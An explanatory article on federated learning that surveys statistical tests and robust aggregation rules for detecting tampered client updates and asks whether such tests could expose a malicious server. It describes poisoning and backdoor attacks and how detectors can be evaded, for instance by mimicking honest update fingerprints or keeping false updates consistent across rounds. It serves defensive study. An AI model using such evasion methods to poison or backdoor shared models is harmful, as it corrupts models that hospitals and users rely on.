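# Can the statistical tests used against tampered client updates in federated averaging expose a malicious server?

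## What do the server and the clients each see in a round of federated averaging?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends the clients the current model, each client trains it on its own data, and the server combines the results into a new model and repeats the process. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and the usual way of combining the results, federated averaging (FedAvg).

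The server cannot see the clients' data, so a client can send back a tampered update, and the clients cannot see inside the server, so it can send out a tampered model. Researchers have developed many statistical tests for tampered updates. It is much less settled whether the same kind of test can help a client detect a tampered model, and the answer depends first on what each side can see.

### One round

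At the start of round $t$ the server holds the global model, a list of parameters $w_t$. The round then goes as follows.

1. The server picks a random set of clients $S_t$ and sends each of them $w_t$.
2. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ training examples, splits them into batches of size $B$ and goes through all of them $E$ times. After each batch $b$ it moves the parameters a little way in the direction that lowers the loss $\ell$, the measure of the model's error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and the client takes about $E n_k / B$ steps in all.
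3. The client sends back its local model $w^k_{t+1}$ or, which comes to the same thing, its update $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$.
4. The server averages, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Clients take several local steps to save communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than when clients reported after a single step. It also matters that clients start from the same parameters. They averaged two digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. The method therefore depends on the server's broadcast, and an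 honest client has to start from whatever the server sends.

As a toy example, suppose the model has one parameter that estimates the average of all the clients' numbers, and its global value is 10. The loss is half the squared distance to the client's own numbers, and the learning rate is 0.5, so each local step covers half the remaining distance to the client's own average. Every client takes two steps on its full data.

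| Client | Examples | Own average | Local model | Update | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 14 | 13 | +3 | 1/4 |
| B | 100 | 18 | 16 | +6 | 1/4 |
| C | 200 | 6 | 7 | −3 | 1/2 |

The weighted average of the updates is 0.75 + 1.5 − 1.5 = +0.75, so the new global model is 10.75. The true average of all 400 numbers is 11, so the round has moved the model three quarters of the way from 10 to the true average.

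### What reaches the server

With plain averaging the server receives three separate updates and three counts of examples, so it can compare the updates with one another, as most of the tests in the literature do. How much it has to compare depends on who the clients are. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-device learning, among phones and other gadgets, from cross-silo learning, among organisations. In a typical cross-device system, such as the phone operator's, the server picks 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a population of a million or more. It will probably see each device only once in a training task, so it has hardly any record of individual clients. A cross-silo system, such as the hospital consortium's, has only 2 to 100 clients, but they are nearly always available and the server can keep a record of each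 one from round to round.

An unprotected update can reveal a lot about a client's data. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) give the example of a keyboard model with a parameter for each word in its vocabulary. A phone's update changes a word's parameter only if the owner typed that word, so the server could identify the typed words from the update's non-zero entries. Because averaging needs only totals, they propose secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates.

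The protocol relies mainly on masks that cancel when the messages are added. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number, the mask, which one of them adds to its message and the other subtracts. In the toy case, the clients' updates multiplied by their numbers of examples are 300, 600 and −600. Say A and B agree on 500, A and C on −200, and B and C on 900, with the first of each pair adding. Then A sends 600, B sends 1,000 and C sends −1,300. These differ from the clients' real contributions but still add up to 300, and dividing by the 400 examples gives +0.75 as before. The real protocol draws the masks uniformly from a fixed range of integers and wraps sums around at the end of that range, so each message on its own looks like noise. Further layers deal with phones that drop out partway and leave masks that no longer cancel.

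Secure aggregation takes away what the server would need to spot a bad client. A server that receives only the combined result, 300, cannot compare the clients' updates, a drawback that *CQSA* (2026), a proposal for a quantum version of the protocol, also points out. Many systems do not use secure aggregation. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fourteen platforms and found that all of them offer FedAvg, eleven have no stated safeguard against tampered updates, and five of the nine industrial ones lack secure aggregation. Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but according to *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026), wider use has been held back because phones must stay online through several exchanges. The paper's newer protocol needs only one message from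 each phone, and its first announced use is in usage statistics, not in model training.

### What reaches a client

A client sees far less than the server. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) lists what a client can use: the model architecture, its own data, the global model it has just received, its own update and, if it stores one extra copy of the parameters, its local model from the last round it took part in. It has nothing from the other clients. Secure aggregation, as Bonawitz and colleagues define it, requires that users learn nothing from the protocol. The protocol also does not require the server to build the next global model from the sum it has obtained.

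Client A in the toy case began the round with 10 and made an update of +3. If the server picks A again, A receives 10.75. If A knows that it holds a quarter of the data, it can subtract its own share of 0.75 and work out that the others contributed zero in total, which is correct because B's +1.5 and C's −1.5 cancel. But A would also receive 10.75 if B and C had not moved at all, or if the server had discarded their updates.

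A phone sees even this only occasionally. Under the system Google used until recently for Gboard, its Android keyboard, a phone could contribute at most once in a set period, such as 144 hours, and many rounds could pass between contributions.

### Two kinds of federation in 2026

The Cancer AI Alliance is a cross-silo case. Fred Hutch (2026), one of its four cancer centres, describes eight pilot projects, including one to predict which patients with cancer in their bones would benefit from early radiation. The researchers send the model to each centre, which trains it on roughly 70% of its own patient records and returns the weights. The merged weights then go back to the centres. Each centre keeps the other 30% of its records to check the finished model, and could also use them to test a model it did not trust. The US National Cancer Institute's *Federated Learning* page describes another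 such network, in which four centres are this year fine-tuning small add-on modules for the medical language model MedGemma and combining only those modules.

Gboard has been the standard example of cross-device federated learning. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, July 2025) reported that every Gboard language model in production trained on user data came from federated learning with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one person. It described the system as having "a trusted server". *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) described the system's replacement. Phones now encrypt their training data and upload it once, and all the training rounds run on the server side inside trusted execution environments, hardware that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can prove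 which program is running. Before uploading, a phone checks that a public log lists the programs that may process its data.

In the new system, a Gboard phone receives no global model to train and computes no update. Daly and colleagues say that in the old system, owners could, with substantial effort, inspect the software on their own phones but could not verify what the server ran. Google has addressed this with attestation, not a statistical test. The guarantee depends on the security of the hardware, and the current generation has known weaknesses. In an ordinary federation, a client such as a hospital still trains whatever model the server sends.

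### Tampering in each direction

A client tampers when it sends an update that honest training on its real data would not have produced. It can falsify the data, the training or the update. Some attackers want to make the global model worse for everyone, while others want to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only on inputs carrying a trigger. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, alone or in collusion with others.

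A malicious server sends out something other than the result of the agreed averaging, whether to extract a client's data, plant a backdoor or spoil the model. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives, for example by trying to reconstruct training examples from an update. Because the global models it sends are correct, no test of a received model can expose it, and the remedy has to be something like secure aggregation or differential privacy. Bonawitz and colleagues designed their protocol mainly against honest-but-curious servers and servers that lie about which phones have dropped out. McMahan and colleagues had conceded from the start that "some trust of the server" remained necessary.

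A client that notices something wrong with the global model may be unable to tell whether another client or the server caused it. If client B multiplies its update by ten and sends +60, the toy model jumps from 10 to 24.25. If all three clients are honest and the server simply sends out 24.25, client A receives the same model.

### Honest spread and false alarms

A statistical test reduces an update or a model to a number, such as the size of the change, and checks whether that number would be surprising if everyone were honest. The tester needs the distribution under honest behaviour, meaning the range of values that honest parties produce and how often each occurs. The tester then sets a threshold and flags any value beyond it. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that the test flags, and the true positive rate is the share of tampered cases that it flags. Moving the threshold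 closer to the normal values raises both rates.

Honest updates in federated learning vary widely because the clients' data differ. If examples were assigned to clients at random, each client's data would be a fair sample of the whole, or IID (independent and identically distributed). Real clients are mostly non-IID. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes differences in the labels, features and quantity of data, and warns that attackers can exploit the skew. In the toy case, IID clients would each have an average near 11 and an update near +0.75, and a threshold of 2 would catch almost any tampering. With the example's non-IID clients, C is honest but moves in the opposite direction from A and B, and a threshold below 6 would throw out B. Extra local training widens the gap; after one step, the updates would have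 been +2, +4 and −2. The mix of clients also changes with the hour, since, as McMahan and colleagues note, speakers of American and British English tend to plug in their phones at different times. A client should expect some movement between successive global models from this change in clients alone.

Rarity makes things harder. Chen and colleagues argue that attackers in real deployments control few clients, because breaking into devices costs money and the server picks participants at random. They calculate that in a federation of 100 clients, with 10 picked per round, an attacker would have to control about 70 to be 99% sure of having at least four in a given round. Now suppose a server receives 1,000 updates of which one is bad, and its test has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It will flag about ten honest clients and, most of the time, the bad one, so that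 more than nine flags in ten are false. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of cases are tampered,

$$P(\text{tampered} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For half of the flags to be real, the false positive rate has to come down to about one in a thousand, roughly the rate of the tampering itself.

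A server can tolerate a few false positives, since excluding ten honest clients out of a thousand does little harm. A client that makes the same error wrongly suspects the operator of the whole system. A hospital that takes part in 1,000 rounds and tests every global model at a false positive rate of 1% should expect about ten false alarms from an honest server. To reduce that to one, it needs to know what the most unusual 0.1% of honest models look like, which takes thousands of honest examples or a good theory of how they vary. A phone that takes part once every 144 hours sees only about sixty models a year.

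## How does a server spot a client update that differs from the rest?

A server that receives each client's update separately can compare the updates from a single round with each other. If most clients are honest and train on broadly similar data, their updates should resemble each other, and a tampered one may stand out. These cross-client tests assume that the server itself is honest.

Suppose seven clients train a model with one parameter, and their updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 9.0. The average is 2.19, although six of the clients moved the parameter by about 1. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi et al., 2017) proves that if a server adds up the updates with fixed weights, as averaging does, one malicious client that knows the other updates can make the result any value it likes.

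The server can use robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that a few bad updates can barely change. It can also try to identify the client that sent a bad update and exclude that client. Robust aggregation protects the model without identifying malicious clients, so it is of limited use for exposing them, but most detection tests borrow its ideas. In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of updates in the round, $f$ is the number from malicious clients, and $\Delta_{i,j}$ is client $i$'s update to parameter $j$.

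### Rules that limit influence

The median is the middle value after sorting. For the seven updates it is 1.1, and it would still be 1.1 if the last client had sent 9,000. In a model with many parameters the server takes the median of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean is a compromise with the average. For each parameter the server drops a share $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages those of the remaining clients, $U_j$:

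$$\text{trmean}_\beta(j) = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{i \in U_j} \Delta_{i,j}$$

With $\beta = 1/7$ the server drops 0.9 and 9.0, and the other five values average 1.08.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy these two rules can preserve. In their setting each machine holds $N$ examples from the same distribution and reports the gradient for a single step, which is simpler than the several local steps of FedAvg. If a share $\alpha$ of the machines is malicious, then for a standard class of problems no rule can push the error in the learned parameters below the order of

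$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

The $1/\sqrt{n}$ term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as more machines join. The $\alpha$ term does not shrink, so some damage remains however many honest machines take part. The trimmed mean reaches this limit, up to logarithmic factors, but the server has to choose $\beta$ in advance, with $\alpha \le \beta < 1/2$. The median has no such parameter and comes close to the limit when each machine has plenty of data.

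Yin and colleagues also spread 60,000 images of handwritten digits at random over 40 machines, two of which had wrong labels on every image, with each 0 marked as a 9, each 1 as an 8 and so on. A simple classifier trained by averaging reached 88.0% accuracy without the bad machines and 76.8% with them. Replacing the average with the median raised accuracy to 87.2%, and using the trimmed mean raised it to 86.9%. By the formula, the loss here should be small, since $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.16.

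Large models are harder to protect this way because small errors in separate parameters add up. If each of $d$ parameters is off by $\delta$, the whole model is off by $\delta\sqrt{d}$. When the server can assume only that the honest gradients have a limited spread, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) puts the worst-case error of both rules at $\sqrt{d}$ times that of the best known estimators. For a small network with 29,132 parameters, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 171.

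The geometric median avoids working parameter by parameter. It treats every update as a point in space and looks for the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\min_z \sum_{k=1}^{n} \alpha_k \,\lVert z - \Delta_k \rVert$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is client $k$'s weight. The average minimises the sum of squared distances, so a remote point pulls it strongly. If the distances are not squared, points of equal weight pull equally hard at any distance, so a majority of nearby points keeps the result close to them. With a single parameter and equal weights, the result is the ordinary median. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) computes the general result by averaging repeatedly, each time giving less weight to updates far from the latest estimate.

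Blanchard and colleagues took a different route and let the server pick one client's update to stand for the whole round. They first considered picking the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This works against one malicious client but fails against two, because one can drag the centre of the group far away while the other sits near the new centre. Their rule, Krum, therefore counts only near neighbours. Each update gets the score

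$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{N}(i)$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to update $i$, and the server uses the update with the lowest score. If the server assumes one malicious client among the seven, each update has four neighbours. The updates of 1.0 and 1.1 then score 0.03, those of 0.9 and 1.2 score 0.10, and 9.0 scores about 250. Krum settles the tie by client number and returns 1.0 or 1.1.

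Krum requires $n > 2f+2$. At most $f$ of an update's $n-f-2$ neighbours can be malicious, so at least $n-2f-2 \geq 1$ are honest. Krum can still select a malicious update, but only if that update lies close to honest ones.

The guarantee also requires that honest gradients all come from the same distribution and that the true gradient be long compared with their spread. With 20 malicious clients among 100, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the true gradient to be about 36 times as long as the typical distance between it and an honest client's gradient. Gradients shrink as training converges, so the condition eventually fails, and the proof shows only that the model reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat. Krum also discards every update but one, whereas a variant, m-Krum, averages several selected updates.

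*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) argued that an aggregation rule can converge and still produce a poor model. Its remedy, Bulyan, repeatedly applies a rule such as Krum to select a set of updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the selected values closest to their median. Bulyan needs $n \geq 4f+3$ clients to tolerate $f$ malicious ones, so it needs at least seven to tolerate one.

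All these rules lose some accuracy when clients' data differ. In the earlier three-client example, weighted averaging moved the model from 10 to 10.75, towards the true value of 11. The plain median of the three updates is +3, which would move the model to 13, further from the true value than where it started. The median ignores how much data each client holds, so C's update counts as only one of three even though C held half the data.

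Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, reports a small test on synthetic data made to resemble fraud detection. Twenty clients with non-IID data trained for three local epochs per round, and five of them sent back updates that were reversed and doubled. Accuracy was 84.1% without the attack. Under attack, it was 67.7% with plain averaging and 76.7% with a trimmed mean that dropped 30% at each end, which recovered only about half the loss. When Nayak also added noise to the updates for differential privacy, accuracy fell to 65.1%, below plain averaging, because noise widens the spread of honest updates, on which the trimmed mean depends.

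### Tests that name a culprit

The median of the seven updates is the same whether the seventh client is a saboteur or a hospital with unusual patients, so the server can't use it to decide whether to investigate that client. A detection test has to separate suspicious clients from the rest. If it does this correctly, the server can average all the honest updates and lose almost nothing.

The most familiar test is the z-score, which is the distance from the average divided by the standard deviation. A common rule flags anything beyond three standard deviations. The seven updates have a standard deviation of 2.78, so the z-score of 9.0 is

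$$z = \frac{9.0 - 2.19}{2.78} = 2.45$$

and the rule misses it. No value would have been large enough. The outlier raises the standard deviation that the test measures it against, and this puts a ceiling on its score. If the outlier lies a distance $D$ above the average, the other $n-1$ values must lie a total of $D$ below it. Their squared distances add up to at least $D^2/(n-1)$, with the minimum when they share the gap equally. The variance $s^2$ is the average of all $n$ squared distances, so

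$$s^2 \geq \frac{1}{n}\left(D^2 + \frac{D^2}{n-1}\right) = \frac{D^2}{n-1}, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad z = \frac{D}{s} \leq \sqrt{n-1}$$

The highest possible z-score is 2.449 with seven clients and exactly 3 with ten. A three-sigma rule flags only scores above 3, so it can never flag anyone in a round with ten clients or fewer.

Larger rounds do not solve the problem if malicious clients cooperate. By the same argument, when $k$ clients send the same extreme value, none of them can score above $\sqrt{(n-k)/k}$. If the group makes up a tenth of the round, its members therefore score at most 3 however large the round is, an effect statisticians call masking.

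The usual repair is to replace both parts of the z-score with medians. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance from the median. The seven updates lie 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 7.9 from 1.1, so their MAD is 0.1. For normally distributed data the standard deviation is about 1.48 times the MAD, which makes the two scales comparable:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|9.0 - 1.1|}{1.48 \times 0.1} \approx 53$$

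None of the honest updates scores above 1.4. If three of the seven clients had sent 9.0, their MAD scores would still be about 27, but their z-scores could not exceed 1.15.

The MAD test measures only how unusual a client's update is, so it applies equally to honest and malicious clients. Suppose five hospitals send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1, and two honest children's hospitals with quite different patients both send −2. Each children's hospital scores about 20, so the server would exclude both.

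Some filters exclude a set number of clients regardless of their scores. Cajaraville-Aboy, Fernández-Vilas and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning*, studied federations with no server, in which clients exchange models with their neighbours and run the tests themselves. In their experiment, each client received eight models, of which at most two were malicious. One of their filters keeps the five models closest to the median of the eight, so it rejects three in every round, even when all eight are honest. To reduce such rejections, they combine it with two other filters and accept any model that passes at least two of the three.

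Another drawback of distance in neural networks is that a few parameters can dominate it. *MANDERA* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) found that the scale of gradient values ranged from $10^{-4}$ to $10^3$ across parameters. Its method replaces the values with ranks.

1. The server puts the updates in a matrix, with one row for each client and one column for each parameter.
2. In each column it replaces the values with their ranks, from 1 for the largest to $n$ for the smallest. Ties share the average rank.
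3. For each client it computes the mean and the standard deviation of that client's ranks over all parameters.
4. It sorts the clients into two groups according to these two numbers, using a standard clustering method called K-means, and treats the larger group as honest.

A client's rank on one parameter is weak evidence of tampering. In the seven updates, 9.0 would have rank 1, but some client has rank 1 even when all of them are honest. The method therefore uses the mean and standard deviation of each client's ranks over thousands of parameters. An honest client among 100 should rank high on some parameters and low on others more or less at random, which gives a mean rank of about 50.5 and a standard deviation of about 29. A client that sends very large random noise has the same mean rank, but most of its ranks are near 1 or 100, so its standard deviation approaches 50. Clients that all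 send the same slightly lowered value have tied ranks, and both the mean and the standard deviation of those ranks differ from an honest client's.

Zhu and colleagues proved that, with enough parameters and data per step, the honest and malicious groups almost always separate for the attacks they studied. One exception is an attacker who adds noise with the same spread as the honest updates. The proof assumes that honest clients' data are IID and that parameters vary independently. They tested 100,000 random pairs of parameters and found no sign of correlation.

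In the experiments, 100 clients trained image classifiers, and 5 to 30 of them were malicious. The attacks added noise, reversed the update, cancelled the round's total or shifted every parameter slightly. The table gives results for digit recognition with 30 clients sending reversed updates. Without an attack, accuracy was 98.45% when the images were split at random and 98.12% when they were split by writer, with about five writers per client.

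| Rule | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, split by writer | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 96.14% | 94.55% | 10 ms |
| Trimmed mean | 95.56% | 93.75% | 4 ms |
| Krum | 96.69% | 93.84% | 1,352 ms |
| Bulyan | 98.13% | 97.66% | 27,209 ms |
| MANDERA | 98.40% | 98.14% | 643 ms |

MANDERA beat the other rules here, even though Zhu and colleagues told Krum and Bulyan the true number of malicious clients. Across all the attacks on the random split, it found nearly every malicious client. The clients it flagged were nearly always malicious, except when only a few clients reversed their updates. Near the end of training, honest updates are close to zero, so a reversed update looks much like the rest.

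The method would likely do worse in practice. Each client in these tests reported a gradient from a batch of ten images, whereas FedAvg clients take many steps and drift further apart. Splitting digits by writer is also a mild form of non-IID data, because every writer still writes all ten digits. Finally, K-means with two groups always returns two groups, so the method would flag some clients even in a round with no tampering. The tests didn't include such a round, as each had at least five malicious clients.

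Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) designed *TinyGuard* to need little enough computation for large models. Krum compares every pair of clients over every parameter, so its computation grows with the square of the number of clients. TinyGuard reduces each update to a short fingerprint: three measures of the update's size, each layer's share of the total, the mean, variance and skewness of its values, the proportion that are almost zero, and how much of the update is in its largest entries. The server then takes the median fingerprint, measures each client's distance from it and converts that distance into a MAD score. It excludes clients with scores above a threshold $\lambda$, usually between 2 and 3, and averages the rest with FedAvg.

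In the main tests, 50 clients held non-IID data and 20% of them were malicious. Averaged over four attacks, accuracy on digit recognition was 96.7% with TinyGuard, 95.9% with the trimmed mean and 75.8% with Krum. Krum did far worse than in Zhu and colleagues' tests, probably because a single client's update is a poor substitute for the average when every client has a different mix of classes. On images of clothing with mislabelled data, Krum reached only 25.1%, against 77.3% for the trimmed mean. On the three tests with transformer models, the trimmed mean beat TinyGuard by 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points. TinyGuard's main advantage is therefore that it needs less computation, which matters more as models grow.

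It is less clear how well TinyGuard identifies malicious clients. Mahdavi and colleagues report a detection precision, the share of flagged clients that really are malicious, of about 0.80 whether $\lambda$ is 2.5 or 10, although a looser threshold should flag fewer honest clients. In those runs 80% of the clients were honest, so a test that flagged nobody would also classify 80% of them correctly. Mahdavi and colleagues don't report the true positive rate, which would show what share of the malicious clients TinyGuard caught. In the same follow-up experiments, accuracy under reversed updates is 67.8%, while the main table lists 95.3% for the same attack, number of clients and malicious share.

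The algorithm's design gives reason to doubt that it can detect a reversed update. Reversing an update changes its mean and skewness but leaves its size measures, layer shares and variance the same. As written, the algorithm does not rescale these features before it measures distance. One size measure, the sum of all absolute values, can be hundreds of times larger than the next, so it would hide the changes in mean and skewness.

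Mahdavi and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows the method and tries to match an honest fingerprint while pushing the model in a chosen direction. As the match got closer, the update's alignment with that direction fell from 0.33 to 0.07, where 1 is perfect alignment. An attacker could also stay within the spread of honest clients without matching one closely, which limits every test that compares clients.

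### Why the honest clients must be in the majority

Statisticians measure the robustness of a rule by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the values that someone would have to replace to push the result arbitrarily far. It is $1/n$ for the average of $n$ values, since replacing one is enough, and about one half for the median. Among seven clients, three malicious ones cannot push the median beyond the range of the honest updates, but four can put it anywhere. The trimmed mean breaks down once the malicious share exceeds $\beta$, and in Nayak's simulation this happened close to the chosen 30%.

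The table lists how many malicious clients each method can tolerate in principle.

| Method | Condition | Limit with 10 updates | Limit with 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $f = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Median, geometric median | $n \geq 2f+1$ | 4 | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | $f \leq \beta n$, $\beta < 1/2$ | 4 | 49 |
| Krum | $n \geq 2f+3$ | 3 | 48 |
| Bulyan | $n \geq 4f+3$ | 1 | 24 |
| MANDERA, TinyGuard | $f < n/2$ | 4 | 49 |

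A server that only compares client updates cannot guarantee an accurate result once half the clients are malicious. Suppose half the clients send updates near 1 and the other half send updates near 9. The right answer is about 1 if the first group is honest and about 9 if the second group is. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so its rule gives the same answer, which must be off by at least 4 in one of them. An attacker can make this error as large as they like by widening the gap between the groups. Detection fails in the same way, because a test that treats the larger group as honest will flag the honest clients once they are outnumbered.

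The majority must also hold among the clients the server picks in each round. If the server draws ten clients at random from a federation of 100, 20 of which are malicious, there is about an 11% chance that at least four of the ten are malicious, which is too many for Krum. There is about a 2.5% chance of five or more, which is enough to break the median. Chen and colleagues' much higher figure of about 70 clients is for near certainty in one particular round, and an attacker who can wait needs far fewer.

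A server that doesn't rely on an honest majority of clients needs other evidence. FLDetector, for example, compares each client's update with a prediction based on that client's past updates, and FLTrust compares it with an update that the server computes on its own small trusted dataset.

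## How can a server judge an update without relying on the other clients?

FLDetector is a history test, which checks a client against its own record, and FLTrust is a reference-data test, which uses data the server trusts. In principle, neither kind needs a second client in the round, though most published methods still use the other clients at some point.

### Predicting a client's next update

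If an honest client computes every update from the same local data, its updates change between rounds only because the global model has changed, and the server knows by how much. *FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) uses this to predict the update each client should send next.

They take the update to be $g_i^t$, client $i$'s gradient in round $t$ after a single step of training. The prediction is

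$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $\hat H^t$ estimates the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. In the three-client example, a client's gradient is the global value minus the client's own average, so the curvature is exactly 1. At a global value of 10, clients A, B and C have gradients of −4, −8 and +4. When the model moves to 10.75, the server predicts −3.25, −7.25 and +4.75, which is what honest clients will send. B and C look suspicious next to each other, but each agrees with its own past.

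For a real model, $\hat H^t$ would need an entry for every pair of parameters. FLDetector avoids this with L-BFGS, a standard approximation based on how the global model and the aggregated update changed over the last ten rounds. It uses the same estimate for every client.

1. The server measures the distance $d_i^t = \lVert \hat g_i^{\,t} - g_i^{\,t} \rVert$ between each client's predicted and actual update.
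2. It divides each distance by the sum over all clients, since predictions are worse in some rounds than in others.
3. It averages the result over the last $N = 10$ rounds to get a suspicion score:

$$s_i^t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=0}^{N-1} \frac{d_i^{\,t-r}}{\sum_j d_j^{\,t-r}}$$

4. It uses the gap statistic, a method for choosing the number of clusters, to check whether the scores form more than one group.
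5. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups with K-means, removes the group with the higher scores and restarts training without it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, 28 of them malicious, that trained an image classifier on non-IID shares of a colour photo dataset. The table gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Median |
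|---|---|---|
| Lowers overall accuracy | 100%, 10% | 100%, 0% |
| Backdoor with enlarged updates | 86%, 11% | 100%, 0% |
| Backdoor with the trigger split among clients | 89%, 11% | 100%, 0% |
| Backdoor with updates kept within a normal range | 64%, 14% | 93%, 15% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that FLDetector does better with the median because a robust global update gives a better estimate of the curvature. The method therefore still depends on the other clients for both that estimate and the final clustering.

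A backdoor can succeed even when the server misses only a few malicious clients. On handwritten digits with plain averaging, FLDetector caught 25 of the 28 clients that sent enlarged updates, but the backdoor still worked on 99.6% of images with the trigger. On the photographs, the same kind of backdoor worked 91.2% of the time with the median alone and 2.4% of the time with the median and FLDetector together.

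The curvature term matters too. Zhang and colleagues tested detection without it by predicting that each client would repeat its last update. On handwritten characters, with median aggregation and the attack on overall accuracy, the true positive rate fell from 100% to 46% and the false positive rate rose from 0% to 28%.

### When an honest client misses its prediction

If $H_i^t$ is the true curvature of client $i$'s own loss, an honest client's prediction error is

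$$g_i^{\,t} - \hat g_i^{\,t} = (H_i^t - \hat H^t)(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

The error grows as the client's data differs more from everyone else's and as the global model moves further, so a client with unusual data may look dishonest while the model is changing quickly. Zhang and colleagues start testing only at round 50 because the first few dozen rounds can be unstable. Drift in a client's data also causes false alarms. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its gradient changes in a way the formula doesn't account for, and the resulting error stays in its score for ten rounds.

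All of Zhang and colleagues' detection tables include malicious clients. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tested FLDetector in rounds with no malicious clients, on five image datasets. They report that it classified only 52% to 68% of the clients correctly, which means it flagged about a third to a half of the honest clients. Part of the reason may be that FLDetector rescales the clients' scores to run from 0 to 1 before clustering them, so small differences among honest clients can look as large as the gap between honest and malicious ones.

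These figures need some caution, however. One version of Dou and colleagues' own method flags every client whose model has an above-median loss on a test set. It should therefore flag about half the clients in every round, yet in their table it classified 92% to 99% of clients correctly when all were honest.

### When the past is already poisoned

FLDetector can detect only a change in a client's behaviour, though it does not need a clean record. If client A has been honest and then reverses its update, the server in the example above predicts −3.25 and receives +3.25, an error of 6.5. If A has reversed its updates from the start, and the model moves as before, A sends +4 and then +3.25. The server predicts 4.75 for the second update, so the error is only 1.5.

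Zhang and colleagues prove that, with IID data and a small enough learning rate, a client that reverses every update has a higher expected score than an honest one. But in their proof the server predicts the reversed update from an honest earlier one, so the result covers only a client that has just started reversing its updates. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that FLDetector is ineffective against false updates that stay consistent across rounds.

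FLDetector also requires the server to recognise the same client from one round to the next, so it does not suit a typical federation of phones. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, every client took part in every round.

### Following a client over a longer period

Some methods track a simpler quantity than the whole update. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) uses the training loss that each client reports. The server computes the relative change in this loss since the previous round, $|\ell_i^t - \ell_i^{t-1}| / \ell_i^{t-1}$. If the loss jumps, or barely changes while it is still high, the server gives the client less weight for several rounds.

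The evidence for this method is weak. In a test with five clients, one of them malicious, it reached 84% accuracy on digit recognition after 20 rounds, against 41% for FedAvg. The malicious client falsified its reported loss, but FedAvg does not use that number, so it is unclear why FedAvg did so badly. A malicious client could also report a believable loss.

Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, look for small changes in the structure of a client's updates that keep going in the same direction. Their method, FedMAST, combines several tests, and the one that relies most on history treats the update to each layer as a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how much of the change lies along each of a set of independent directions. The server computes the share of the largest singular value and the entropy, which is high when the change is spread evenly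 over many directions. It expresses both as MAD scores relative to the other clients in the round and subtracts the first from the second to get $s$. It then updates a running average for the client:

$$D_{\text{new}} = 0.7\,D_{\text{old}} + 0.3\,s$$

A client that scores 0.8 every round has an average of 0.8. Random scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 partly cancel, so their average has a standard deviation of about 0.42. A weak but persistent signal therefore stands out after enough rounds.

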